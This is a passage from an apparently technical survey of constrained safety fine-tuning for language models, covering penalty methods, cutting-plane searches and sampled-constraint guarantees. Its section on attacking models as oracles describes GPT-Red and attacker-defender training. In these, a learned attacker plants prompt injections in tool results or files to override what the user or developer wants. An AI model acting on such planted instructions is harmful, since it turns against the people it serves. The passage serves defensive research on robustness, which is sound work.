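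Another option is to penalize only the worst violation in each batch. With 100 uniform samples per batch and a weight of 4, the one-variable solution is θ = 0.007, compared with 0.33 for the averaged hinge at the same weight. Under the rarer distribution, θ is still 0.16. Few batches contain a small x, so the worst violation in a batch can be much smaller than the worst over all prompts.

### Hinges, slack and clipped multipliers

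The equivalence between an averaged hinge of weight γ and slack at a linear price of γ takes one line to derive. Fix the weights θ and look for the cheapest slack on one prompt. It has to be at least g(x, θ) and can't be negative, so the best choice is u(x) = max(0, g(x, θ)). Substituting this gives

max over θ and u of F(θ) − γ·E_x[ u(x) ] = max over θ of F(θ) − γ·E_x[ max(0, g(x, θ)) ].

The dual takes one more step. Attach a multiplier λ(x) to each relaxed constraint g ≤ u and collect the terms in u:

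F(θ) − E_x[ λ(x)·g(x, θ) ] − E_x[ (γ − λ(x))·u(x) ].

If λ(x) exceeds γ on a set of prompts with positive probability, raising the slack there increases this expression without limit, so such multipliers give no useful upper bound. If λ(x) is at most γ everywhere, the best slack is zero, which leaves the ordinary Lagrangian. Boero and colleagues prove their result on capped multipliers this way.

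In the one-variable example with γ = 18, the hinge penalty gives θ = 0.1 and a penalized objective of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The clipped multipliers equal 18 for x below 0.1 and zero elsewhere, so their total mass is 1.8 instead of 2. The dual value is also 0.90.

The hinge penalty and the stored multiplier differ mainly in whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first. On a single prompt, the hinge penalty γ·max(0, g) is the largest value of λ·g for λ between 0 and γ. It therefore acts like a multiplier that jumps to γ as soon as the policy violates the limit and to zero as soon as it complies. A stored multiplier moves between the same bounds in small steps while training adjusts the policy. In convex problems, the order does not change the optimal value.

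A clipped multiplier and a hinge penalty give different results for the problem of maximizing t² subject to t ≤ 0.5. The multiplier form has a duality gap of 0.25, and clipping the multiplier at 2 doesn't change the gap because the optimal multiplier is 1. With a hinge penalty of weight 2, the penalized objective has its maximum at t = 0.5, with the correct value of 0.25. A hinge penalty, like the augmented Lagrangian, can therefore close a duality gap.

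The required penalty weight is then larger than the optimal multiplier. In general, it is the largest ratio, over all infeasible policies, of the gain in the objective over F* to the violation that the penalty measures. In the t² example, this ratio is (t² − 0.25)/(t − 0.5) = t + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at t = 1. For a network, nobody can compute this maximum in advance.

Because of the equivalence, a learning guarantee also applies to penalties. The previous section's bound of 2ζ₀ + γζ is derived by assuming that the optimal multiplier density never exceeds γ, which clipping enforces. Boero and colleagues show that the clipped problem always has optimal multipliers and obeys the same bound with probability at least 1 − 5δ. This holds even for distributions on which the strict problem has no useful rate, provided the ordinary sampling errors shrink.

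### Training at a kink

A gradient method with a fixed step size can't settle at a kink. In the 2t − t² example, with a step size of 0.01 and a weight of 10, each step that starts below the limit raises t by about 0.01. The first step that starts above it lowers t by about 0.09, and t then starts rising again. Roughly one step in ten therefore starts above the limit. That share times the weight is 1, so the hinge reproduces the optimal multiplier on average.

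Because the downward steps are much larger than the upward ones, t is usually below the limit and the policy loses some reward. With a weight of 1.5, the downward step is only about 0.005. A weight slightly above the threshold therefore trains better than a very large one, but finding it requires estimating the multiplier, which the method was supposed to avoid. Shrinking the step size over time also narrows the band.

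Quadratic penalties have no kink, but they become stiff. Reducing the violation to 0.005 takes α = 99, and gradient steps then diverge unless the step size is below 0.01, compared with a limit of 1 without the penalty. Burke mentions a separate difficulty with kinks, the Maratos effect, which prevents otherwise fast algorithms from converging quickly near a solution and has led to several corrections. Fine-tuning with ordinary gradient steps doesn't reach the fast-convergence regime, so oscillation and noise matter more than the Maratos effect.

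Large weights cause problems when prompts are rare. A prompt that occurs once in a thousand has a threshold weight of 1,000 and appears in about 10 percent of batches of 100. When it appears, the gradient of its penalty with respect to t is ten times as large as the objective's, and in most other batches no penalty opposes the objective. If the training code divides by one plus the weight, as Dai and colleagues do with their multiplier, the reward's gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,001 on every prompt, including those that were never over the limit.

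With a non-convex model, training can also stop at an infeasible policy. With the objective t² and a hinge of weight 1.8, the best policy is t = 0.5, because the weight exceeds 1.5. But the slope above the limit is 2t − 1.8, which is positive for t above 0.9. A run that starts at t = 0.95 therefore climbs to t = 1, where the model answers every time, and stays there. A weight above 2 prevents this because it makes the slope negative everywhere above the limit.

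Training can also get stuck at points that no penalty weight removes. If every small change to a network's parameters increases the violation, a larger penalty weight only makes that point harder to leave. Conn and Gould warn that their penalty can introduce undesirable local minima, and their theorem for non-convex problems guarantees only that a good local solution of the original problem is also one of the penalized problem. Training needs a guarantee in the opposite direction. *A new exact penalty method for semi-infinite programming problems* (2014) shows, for a different penalty, that any local solution of the penalized problem leads to one of the original if the weight is large enough. That result is for constraints that vary continuously over their index set, which constraints on prompts don't.

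Training can also stall when a policy almost always complies with a harmful prompt. If it complies 99.9 percent of the time, then in 99.2 percent of batches of eight sampled responses, all eight are harmful. For an algorithm that learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, the training signal in those batches is zero, and it stays zero under a larger penalty weight.

### Noise from sampled responses

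So far the penalties have used the exact expected cost on each prompt. Training has to estimate it from K sampled responses, and the hinge of a noisy estimate is too high on average. At a prompt exactly at its limit, estimates above the limit incur a penalty, and those below it earn no credit to make up for this. If the cost of single responses has standard deviation σ and the error is roughly normal, the average charge per unit of weight is

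σ/√(2πK) ≈ 0.40·σ/√K.

For K = 8 this is 0.14σ. Halving it takes four times as many responses.

The hard prompt allows an exact calculation. Each response costs 0 or 1, the limit is 0.1, and one harmful response in eight already puts the estimate over the limit. If the policy complies with probability p, the average sampled hinge is

p − 0.1 + 0.1·(1 − p)⁸.

At p = 0.1 it equals 0.043, although the true violation is zero. Noise also smooths out the kink. The slope at the limit is 0.62 times the weight, where the exact hinge jumps from zero to the full weight, and even at p = 0 it is still 0.2 times the weight. The best compliance rate then depends on the weight, as it does with a quadratic penalty:

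| Weight | Compliance, exact expected cost | Compliance, 8 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 1.3% |

The smoothed hinge is too weak at the exact threshold, so the policy exceeds its limit, and at higher weights the policy refuses more often than the limit requires. The agreement at weight 5 is a coincidence of this example, so a developer can't rely on just any weight that is "large enough". The supervised constraints of Hounie and colleagues, which compute probabilities directly, keep the hinge's kink.

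Estimation error affects the three penalties to different degrees. A hinge of the average pools all responses in the batch, so with 1,000 prompts and eight responses each, the expected penalty at the limit is about 0.0045σ. With the averaged hinge, it is still the full 0.14σ on each prompt at its limit. The worst-prompt penalty selects for large errors as well as large violations. If all 1,000 prompts are exactly at their limits and the errors are normal, the highest estimate exceeds its limit by about 1.15σ on average.

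Applying the hinge to each response and then averaging removes this bias, because each scored response enters the penalty separately, but it changes the penalty to E_y[ max(0, c(x, y) − b) ]. This penalty is never smaller than the hinge of the prompt's expected cost, and it reaches zero only if responses over the limit have probability zero. On the hard prompt, each harmful response incurs a penalty of 0.9 times the weight and harmless responses incur none, so the expected penalty is proportional to p, with no kink at p = 0.1. A weight of 3.55 happens to give 10 percent compliance, and a weight of 10 gives 0.034 percent.

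The difference is larger with signed costs. If 80 percent of responses to a prompt have a cost of 5 and the other 20 percent have a cost of −20, the expected cost is zero, so the prompt meets a limit of zero. But a hinge penalty applied to each response averages 4 times the penalty weight. This penalty in effect applies the limit to every response separately, and ordinary fine-tuning can't fully meet that requirement.

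## Theory of cutting-plane methods

Multipliers and penalties act only on prompts that appear in training. A cutting-plane method adds a search for the missing ones.

### The exchange algorithm

Blankenship and Falk published the standard version in 1976. Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023), in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*, write it as a loop, which for prompts becomes:

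1. Find the policy θ_k with the best objective among all policies that satisfy the constraints on the current list.
2. Use an oracle, meaning any search procedure, to find the prompt x_k with the largest violation g(x, θ_k).
3. If that violation is at most a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add x_k to the list and return to step 1.

Every list leaves out some constraints, so the value in step 1 is at least as good as F*, the best value under all the constraints. As the list grows, the value stays the same or moves closer to F*.

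In the one-variable example, which requires θ ≤ x for all x between 0 and 1, starting the list with x = 0.5 gives θ = 0.5 as the first solution. Its largest violation is at x = 0, and adding that point gives the exact solution, θ = 0. The search thus finds the only point that carries the dual measure, whereas random sampling never draws it.

Suppose the oracle searches only x ≥ 0.05. It returns x = 0.05, the next solution is θ = 0.05, and the second search finds no violation. The algorithm stops and reports success, although θ violates every constraint with x < 0.05. Under the earlier distribution, which makes small x extremely rare, a draw lands below 0.05 about once in 180 million times, so testing on random samples would hardly ever reveal the mistake.

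### What the convergence theorem assumes

By the classical theorem, the values from step 1 converge to F* if the sets of permitted weights and constraint indices are compact, the objective and the violation are continuous, and steps 1 and 2 both find global optima.

López and Still (2005) prove in *Semi-Infinite Programming* that the solutions converge too. All the policies θ_k lie in the compact set allowed by the first list, so some subsequence of them converges to a limit. The objective at the limit is at least as good as F*, because every list gives a relaxation of the full problem. To show that the limit is feasible, let x_k be the prompt whose constraint θ_k violates most. Every later policy satisfies this constraint, because x_k stays on the list. Once θ_k is close to a later policy in the subsequence, continuity implies that θ_k can violate the constraint on x_k only slightly. Since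 this is the largest violation of θ_k, the largest violation shrinks to zero along the subsequence, and the limit is feasible.

Some of this carries over to language models. Small changes in the weights change the token probabilities only slightly, so the expected cost is continuous in θ. The weights need a cap, as they did for the augmented Lagrangian. Jungen, Djelassi and Mitsos (2021) show in *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* that convergence problems can arise without one. The index set causes no formal trouble because the number of possible prompts is finite. Each round adds a new prompt, so the algorithm has to end, but the only guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is the number of possible prompts, which is astronomical.

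The theorem requires global solutions to two steps, which developers can't guarantee for language models. They can't verify that a training run has found the best policy for its list, and if it stops at a worse one, the value in step 1 no longer bounds F*. They also can't search all strings for the worst violation. An approximate oracle would be enough if developers could bound its error, but nobody has such a bound for text. If the oracle always came within 0.01 of the largest violation, for example, a result of zero would mean that no prompt exceeds its limit by more than 0.01.

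Even when all the assumptions hold, every intermediate policy may be infeasible. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) addresses this by fixing a target for the objective. Its algorithm either computes a feasible solution at least that good or proves that none exists, and a binary search over targets finds a nearly optimal feasible solution. Any such proof still requires determining the size of the worst violation, which the NEOS Guide's *Semi Infinite Programming* describes as a global optimization problem.

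### Which constraints to add and which to drop

The most violated constraint isn't always the most useful one to add. Turan and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem from the literature, which is to minimize 10 − θ for θ between 0 and 6, with one constraint for each y between 2 and 6. Each constraint in effect rules out every θ above its y, so the constraint for y = 2 alone gives the solution, θ = 2. But the most violated constraint is always one whose y is just below the current θ, so the first addition lowers θ only from 6 to 5.81, and the algorithm takes 28 iterations to reach 2.

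Turan and colleagues instead add the point that moves the bound furthest, which solves this example with one constraint. Finding that point exactly can be as hard as the original problem, so they use a local search, which still cut the number of iterations considerably in their tests. Red teams (people or programs that look for failures in a model) can make the same slow progress. If the policy learns to refuse only the exact wording a red team found, the next search returns a close variant. López and Still add several constraints per round, one for each local worst point they find, including the global worst. The equivalent for prompts would be to add many different kinds of failure at once.

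Lists of constraints also get long, and the terminology for shortening them varies. Wang and Yuan (2015) reserve the name "exchange method" for algorithms that drop some constraints at each update, whereas the exchange method in López and Still's survey keeps them all. López and Still cite a result that a convex problem with n variables has the same optimal value under some set of n of its constraints, given a condition similar to Slater's. For the one-variable example, that set is x = 0. For a model with seven billion weights, it could contain seven billion prompts, so the result does not guarantee a short list. Hettich and Kortanek (1993), in *Semi-infinite programming*, derive a reduction to finitely many constraints for general nonlinear problems, but it holds only locally.

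In convex problems, dropping a constraint that the solution satisfies with a margin is safe because it doesn't change the solution. If the objective being maximized is also strictly concave, adding a violated constraint lowers the maximum attainable value, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier list of constraints.

If the objective is non-convex, a cutting-plane method can cycle when it drops constraints that are satisfied with a wide margin. Suppose the policy has a single probability t of answering in full, which applies to both a harmful prompt that requires t ≤ 0.5 and a benign one that requires t ≥ 0.2. The objective to maximize is (t − 0.4)², which has peaks at both ends of the range. Without constraints, the best choice is t = 1. The oracle then returns the harmful prompt, and the policy moves to t = 0, which violates the benign prompt's constraint and satisfies the harmful prompt's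 constraint with a wide margin. If the developer drops the harmful prompt because of that margin and adds the benign one, the policy returns to t = 1 and the cycle repeats. If both constraints are kept, the algorithm finds the solution, t = 0.2.

### Reinforcement learning with a continuum of constraints

Zhang and colleagues built two reinforcement learning algorithms on this idea. Their example is a ship that must keep pollution under a limit at every location. In both algorithms, a location corresponds to a prompt for a language model.

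SI-CRL (semi-infinitely constrained reinforcement learning) handles problems with a small table of states and actions. It first uses a fixed dataset to estimate transition probabilities, which are how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The constraints might be impossible to satisfy with these estimates alone, so the algorithm allows any transition probabilities within a confidence range and picks the most favorable ones together with the policy. This problem is a linear program with infinitely many constraints when written in terms of how often each state, action and next state occur together. A dual exchange method solves it with the constraint for one location, searches for the location with the largest excess over its limit, adds that location's constraint, and solves again.

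The guarantees depend on the number of states S and actions A, the width w and dimension m of the region of locations, and the effective horizon H, which is roughly the number of steps before discounting makes further costs negligible. To come within ε of the optimum, SI-CRL needs a number of rounds of order

(w·H·S²·A/ε)^m.

Halving ε multiplies this bound by 4 on a two-dimensional map and by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The proof relies on pollution changing gradually with location. Once a location is on the list, nearby locations nearly satisfy their limits. Each new location must therefore lie some distance from all the earlier ones, and the region can hold only a limited number of them. Prompts lack this continuity, so the argument gives no useful bound for text.

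The amount of data needed is of order S²·A²·H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on the number of constraints, because the cost functions are known and only the transitions need estimating. For a language model, the transitions are known exactly, because each token extends the text, but developers have to estimate the expected cost on every prompt from sampled responses.

SI-CPO (semi-infinitely constrained policy optimization) uses neural networks and doesn't solve any optimization problem to completion. At each iteration, it searches for the most violated constraint. If the violation is within a tolerance, it takes one step to increase the reward and records the policy in a "good set". Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce the cost for that constraint. The final output is a random member of the good set. Apart from errors due to the network, the average reward in the good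 set is within ε of the optimum, and no policy in it exceeds any limit by more than 2ε. This takes of order H⁶/ε² iterations and H¹⁰/ε⁴ interactions with the environment, again up to logarithms. With H = 10, H¹⁰ alone is ten billion, so the bound is more useful for showing how the effort grows than for estimating how much a real run needs. The search requires additional computation, since the random search in the theorem draws a number of points that grows as (w·H/ε)^m.

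Treating a prompt as a location also changes what the tolerance means. The ship has one starting distribution and its route pollutes every location, whereas each prompt starts its own conversation. To fit prompts into the framework, a developer can define a cost for each prompt that counts only when that prompt comes up. The constraint then limits the prompt's probability times its expected cost. If the tolerance on that product is 2ε, the expected cost on the prompt can exceed its limit by as much as 2ε divided by the prompt's probability. With ε = 0.001 and a prompt that comes up in one of every thousand conversations, the permitted excess is 2, which is more than the highest possible cost of 1.

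Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulations. In one, a policy switches between sewage outfalls while keeping pollution under a limit throughout a square region. With nine locations chosen by search, SI-CRL found a much better policy than the same kind of program with nine grid points. It also took less time to reach a given accuracy, because a linear program is quick to solve again after one addition. In the ship-route task, with neural networks for the policy and the value estimates, SI-CPO found an efficient route within all the limits, while a fixed grid of 1,000 locations led to a route that broke them. The search did not make iterations much slower:

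| Method | Sewage, seconds per iteration | Ship route, seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| SI-CPO, new search each time | 0.19 | 11.39 |
| fixed grid of 250 locations | 0.23 | 8.91 |
| fixed grid of 500 locations | 0.30 | 10.05 |
| fixed grid of 1,000 locations | 0.45 | 11.78 |

These are good results for searching over constraints, but searching is easy in two dimensions. In the sewage task, SI-CPO drew 100 random points per iteration, and with that many points in a unit square, the nearest one to any given location is typically about 0.05 away.

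### Drawing hard cases from a distribution

Adversarial training resembles a cutting-plane method with an imperfect oracle. For image classifiers, the search looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible, and training then lowers the loss on the changed image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, write this as a semi-infinite program. Each labeled image gets a ceiling t, and training minimizes the average ceiling subject to

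loss(x + δ) ≤ t for almost every permitted δ.

The multipliers of these constraints form a probability distribution over changes to each image, so training can draw hard changes from it instead of finding the worst one. Robey and colleagues derive the form of the best distribution. The probability density of a change is

max(0, loss(x + δ) − τ)/s,

where τ is a cutoff and s controls the spread. As s shrinks, the distribution concentrates on the changes with the largest loss.

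The spread of this distribution affects the solution. For a fixed s, the average loss under the distribution is below the worst loss, unless the worst loss has positive probability. In the one-variable example with uniform x, the weights decrease linearly from x = 0 and reach zero at x = a. The average x under these weights is a/3, so with a = 0.1 the solution is θ = 0.033 instead of 0. Sampling hard cases comes close to the exact solution only if the distribution is narrow and covers the worst-case inputs.

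The practical algorithm, DALE, doesn't know τ and s, and draws changes with a probability proportional to the loss. It moves each change up the gradient of the log loss with some random noise. Without the noise, this becomes the usual gradient attack. A single multiplier keeps the average loss on unchanged images below a limit ρ. On the CIFAR-10 images, the results were as follows, where TRADES and MART are two earlier defenses:

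| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| gradient attack | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |

Accuracy under attack was between 45.7 and 49.5 percent when the multiplier was fixed at one of ten values between 0.1 and 1.0, so adjusting the multiplier contributed to the gain. The last column also comes from a search. A stronger attack could only lower its percentages, so they are upper bounds on the true robustness.

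### Attacking models as oracles

Gradient attacks on images change pixel values continuously, but text is made of discrete tokens. Developers can optimize an attack token by token. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) points out that such methods often need access to the weights, use many queries and transfer poorly to other models. It trains a language model to generate attacks instead.

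OpenAI's GPT-Red mainly searches for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page, to override what the user or developer wants. The attacker may change only one tool result or some unprivileged files, and an attack that breaks these rules earns zero reward. These rules define the set of constraints to search, which "safe on every prompt" leaves open. GPT-Red can try an attack on the target model, read the response and revise the attack. With the same number of queries, a prompted attacker that could revise its attacks this way succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

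The attacker trains against several defending models that learn at the same time. It earns a reward when a defender fails, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. OpenAI used as much computing power on this as on some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It had used earlier versions of the attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. OpenAI trains an attacker because models trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon overfit to its patterns and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, which is the patching problem again. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most robust model against prompt injection at the time, though Wallace and colleagues still call robustness far from solved.

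*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) works at a smaller scale, with attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter defender. It freezes one model while training the other and switches every few steps. Both models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which earlier work had found unstable for this purpose. Each of the defender's batches includes some benign requests, and rewarding helpful answers to these keeps the defender from refusing everything. The trained defenders were about as safe as those from competing methods and kept their general abilities.

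The attacker's training includes a KL penalty that keeps it near its own reference model. Ideally, this penalty gives a distribution of the same form as π_λ, in which a prompt is more probable the more harm it elicits. Sampling from this distribution, as from Robey and colleagues', produces hard cases instead of only the worst one. In practice, the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent techniques did not solve this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the loss of variety may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks. In the one-variable example, an attacker that has lost variety corresponds to the oracle that searches only part of the range.

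### Forgetting and the cost of retraining

The exchange algorithm keeps every prompt it finds, but training against a live attacker doesn't automatically keep them. Once the defender resists an attack, it no longer earns the attacker any reward, so the attacker produces it less often and it disappears from the batches. But a constraint that the policy satisfies can still be necessary. At the solution of the one-variable example, the constraint at x = 0 holds with equality. If the developer removes it and keeps only the one at x = 0.5, θ returns to 0.5.

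SI-CPO doesn't keep a list either. It doesn't need one because its search covers the whole region at every iteration and returns to a location as soon as the violation there is too large. But an attacker that has settled on a few strategies may not return to an old one for a long time. Developers can guard against this by saving past failures and mixing them into later batches. If the room for saved prompts in each batch is fixed, each prompt comes up less often as the list grows. With 10,000 saved prompts and room for 100 per batch, each comes up once in a hundred batches, and the slow response of stored multipliers becomes a problem again.

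The strict algorithm also retrains the policy to optimality after every addition. The example of Turan and colleagues would require 28 complete training runs. A fine-tuned model can't be re-solved quickly like a linear program, so in practice developers add many failures at once and take more gradient steps from the current weights. This uses less computing power, but the result then depends on the order in which the failures were added, because a non-convex model can stay near a solution that suited an earlier list.

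### When the search finds nothing

A violation that the oracle finds is conclusive unless the cost model is wrong, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the constraints hold. Suppose the oracle in the one-variable example draws 100 random points per round and returns the smallest. After the first round, θ is almost always the smallest of those 100 points. The second round finds a violation only if the smallest of all 200 points is among the new ones, which has a probability of one half. So about half of all runs stop after two searches, with θ still above the true solution of 0.

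Repeating the search helps if the attempts are independent. If each search has a 10 percent chance of finding an existing violation, 20 independent searches will all miss it 12 percent of the time. But repeated runs of the same attacking model will all miss any violation that the model can't find.

A trained attacker may also stop finding failures because it has stopped learning. If its attacks almost never succeed and all refusals score the same, GRPO gives it hardly any signal, just as it gives little to a policy that almost always complies. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start, and grade its attacks on a scale instead of scoring them only as success or failure.

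Wallace and colleagues' comparison shows that the number of attacks found depends heavily on the oracle. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-5.5 with a single attempt did about as well as the human participants. It found more attacks when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the humans. A developer who had relied on the human results would have wrongly counted many scenarios as safe.

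Training to a stricter limit can compensate for a weak search, but only if the developer knows how weak the search is. In the example where the oracle searches only x ≥ 0.05, requiring θ ≤ x − 0.05 gives θ = 0, which satisfies every constraint. The right margin is 0.05 because the violations at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. There is no such guarantee for prompts.

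## Theory of sampled constraints

When a search finds no violation, nobody can say how many it missed. Drawing prompts at random is a cruder way of finding violations, but its misses follow known probabilities. In the scenario approach, the developer draws N prompts independently from the distribution D, trains the best policy that satisfies the constraint on each of them, and then asks how likely the next prompt is to violate its limit. This violation probability is

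V(θ) = P_x[ g(x, θ) > 0 ].

The violation probability V depends on which prompts were sampled, so any guarantee involves both ε, the largest acceptable value of V, and δ, the probability of drawing a sample for which V exceeds ε.

### From one variable to many

In the one-variable example, which minimizes (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x, the sampled solution is the smallest draw. A new x violates its constraint only if it is smaller still. V can therefore exceed ε only if all N draws missed the lowest part of the distribution, the part with probability ε. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − ε, so

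P[ V > ε ] = (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.01, 1,375 draws bring this below one in a million. The formula is the same for every continuous distribution of x and any number of constraints.

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, used sampling for controllers that have to work under every possible value of some uncertain quantity. Their argument relies on how few of the sampled constraints matter. A support constraint is one whose removal changes the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. So some d of the N samples determine the solution, and the other N − d act as a test that it has passed. For a fixed choice of d samples, a solution with V above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). Writing C(N, d) for the number of ways to choose d samples out of N, the total risk is at most

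C(N, d)·(1 − ε)^(N−d).

Adding up the risk over all these choices is wasteful, because only one of them is the right one for a given sample. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, removed the waste. They proved that for every convex problem with d variables, apart from some technical conditions,

P[ V > ε ] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i).

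The right side is the probability that fewer than d of the N draws land in a region of probability ε. For d = 1 it is (1 − ε)^N. No better bound of this kind is possible, because the two sides are equal for problems that always have exactly d support constraints. With ten variables, ε = 1 percent and δ = 1 in 100,000, the new bound requires 2,942 samples and the old one 8,675.

A simpler rule, which follows from a standard bound on binomial probabilities, is that

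N ≥ (2/ε)·( d + ln(1/δ) )

samples are enough. For one variable it requires about twice the 1,375 draws of the exact formula.

### What sampling does to the objective

de Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, reached a related result for problems such as managing a network of queues. They estimate the future cost of each state of the network with a formula that has K adjustable coefficients. A linear program chooses the coefficients, with one constraint for every combination of a state and an action. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of queues, so they enforce only a random sample. With at least

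(4/ε)·( K·ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ) )

samples, every choice of coefficients that satisfies the sampled constraints violates at most a share ε of all the constraints.

This covers solutions that are not optimal, unlike Campi and Garatti's theorem, which applies only to the optimum. That would suit training runs, which usually stop short of the optimum, but it takes more data. In the ten-variable case above, the formula requires about 33,000 samples instead of 2,942.

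De Farias and Van Roy also warn that a solution with few violations can be far from the true one, because in some linear programs relaxing a single constraint moves the solution by an arbitrary amount. They use the special structure of their own problem to bound the error, but the bound holds only if the samples come from a distribution based on how often the optimal policy visits each state. That is the policy the program is supposed to find. Under this sampling assumption, the number of samples needed in their queueing example grows at most with the square of the number of queues, up to logarithmic factors.

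### Why the convex bound fails for fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, d is the number of trained weights. Developers often train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, but even an adapter can have ten million weights. At ε = 1 percent, the simple rule then requires two billion prompts. The exact formula still requires about one billion, because the expected number of prompts in a region of probability ε has to exceed d. With fewer prompts than trained weights, the bound is 1 for every ε, so it gives no information about an adapter of this size trained on ten thousand prompts.

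Fine-tuning isn't convex either, and without convexity the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. Suppose we minimize a single variable θ ≥ 0, and each sample x excludes values of θ less than 0.05 away from x. With samples at 0.03, 0.10 and 0.18, the excluded intervals overlap and the solution is 0.23. Removing any one of the samples opens a gap and lowers the solution, so all three give support constraints, even though there is only one variable. A longer chain of overlapping intervals would give more. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of support constraints has no upper limit.

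Chamon and Ribeiro's sample-size bound doesn't require convexity, but it grows with the VC dimension, which for neural networks generally increases at least in proportion to the number of weights.

### Counting the prompts that determine the policy

The same two researchers later found a way around both obstacles. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, replace d with a number k that the developer determines after solving the problem. It is the size of the smallest group of samples that would give the same solution on its own. They call it the complexity. For each k below N, let t be the solution between 0 and 1 of

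(δ/N)·Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k)·t^(m−k) = C(N, k)·t^(N−k),

and let ε(k) = 1 − t. Then V exceeds ε(k) with probability at most δ, whatever the distribution and however many variables there are. For 10,000 sampled prompts and δ of one in a million, the bound works out as follows:

| Prompts that determine the policy | Share of the sample | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.39% |
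| 100 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 91.7% |

Garatti and Campi tested the theorem on a non-convex problem with two variables and 400 samples. In 500 simulated runs, the complexity ranged from 1 to 9, and the true violation probability was always below the bound.

The theorem requires a procedure whose solution doesn't depend on the order of the samples. Adding a constraint that the solution already satisfies must leave the solution unchanged, and adding one that it violates must change it. An exact optimizer with a fixed rule for ties meets these conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, because an extra prompt changes the batches and training ends at different weights. If the same prompts also contribute to the average reward, nearly all of them affect the solution and k is close to N, so the reward would have to come from a separate, fixed dataset.

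The developer can find k by deleting one prompt at a time, solving again, and leaving the prompt out if the solution stays the same. Even with an exact optimizer, this takes about 10,000 training runs for 10,000 prompts. The number of prompts that remain gives a valid bound even if a smaller group would give the same solution, because ε(k) increases with k.

With hinge penalties, one could instead count the prompts that incur a penalty at any point in training, which takes less computation. A prompt that never exceeds its limit during training adds nothing to the gradient. If the code fixes all its random choices so that deleting such prompts leaves the rest of the run unchanged, the remaining prompts determine the policy. However, the policy may violate a prompt's constraint early on and satisfy it by the end, which breaks the condition about satisfied constraints. Garatti and Campi mention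 bounds that don't need this condition, but these bounds are much looser and still require the final policy to satisfy every sampled constraint. The count k could also easily be in the thousands, because a model that initially complies with most harmful requests incurs a penalty on most of them.

Some problems allow a bound on k before training. Gallo, Falsone and colleagues derive one in *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints* for problems where the decision and the uncertain quantities enter the constraints separately. If a prompt's violation were the sum of a term that depends only on the weights and a term that depends only on the prompt, the same prompt would be the hardest for every policy, and its constraint would imply all the others. In a language model, the hardest prompt depends on the weights, so the violation does not separate this way.

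Garatti and Campi also expect regularization, which pulls the solution toward a chosen starting point, to reduce the complexity. The KL penalty does this by pulling the fine-tuned model toward the reference model. But the complexity drops to zero only if the starting point already satisfies the constraints, and developers usually add safety constraints because the reference model doesn't satisfy them.

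Adding slack to the constraints doesn't avoid the problem. Garatti and Campi extend their theorem to constraints relaxed with a linear penalty, and every sampled constraint that the solution still violates counts toward k. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts remain over the limit, the bound is at least 1.7 percent.

### Testing on fresh prompts

A developer can avoid these difficulties by testing the finished policy on prompts that had no influence on training. The number of prompts needed then doesn't depend on the number of weights. If V were above 1 percent, the probability that 299 fresh prompts all pass would be less than 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. So if none of the 299 prompts produces a violation, the test shows at 95 percent confidence that V is at most 1 percent. Reducing the test's failure probability to one in a million takes 1,375 prompts, as in the one-variable example.

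If the test finds one violation, reaching the same conclusion at 95 percent confidence takes 473 prompts. This is Campi and Garatti's sum with d = 2. In general, their bound for a problem with d variables equals the bound for a fixed policy that has d − 1 violations in a fresh test of the same size. With ten million weights, the training set therefore provides as much assurance as a fresh test with almost ten million violations.

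The policy must not change in response to the test. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* studies a procedure that alternates between solving a sampled problem and checking the solution on new samples. Repeated attempts lower the confidence level. If a developer tests 20 versions that all have V above 1 percent, each on its own 299 prompts, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 percent. Using 597 prompts per test keeps that chance below 5 percent.

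A test also has to bound the share of harmful responses on each prompt. If it draws only one response per prompt, 299 harmless responses bound only the average share over all prompts.

### Chance constraints and the size of violations

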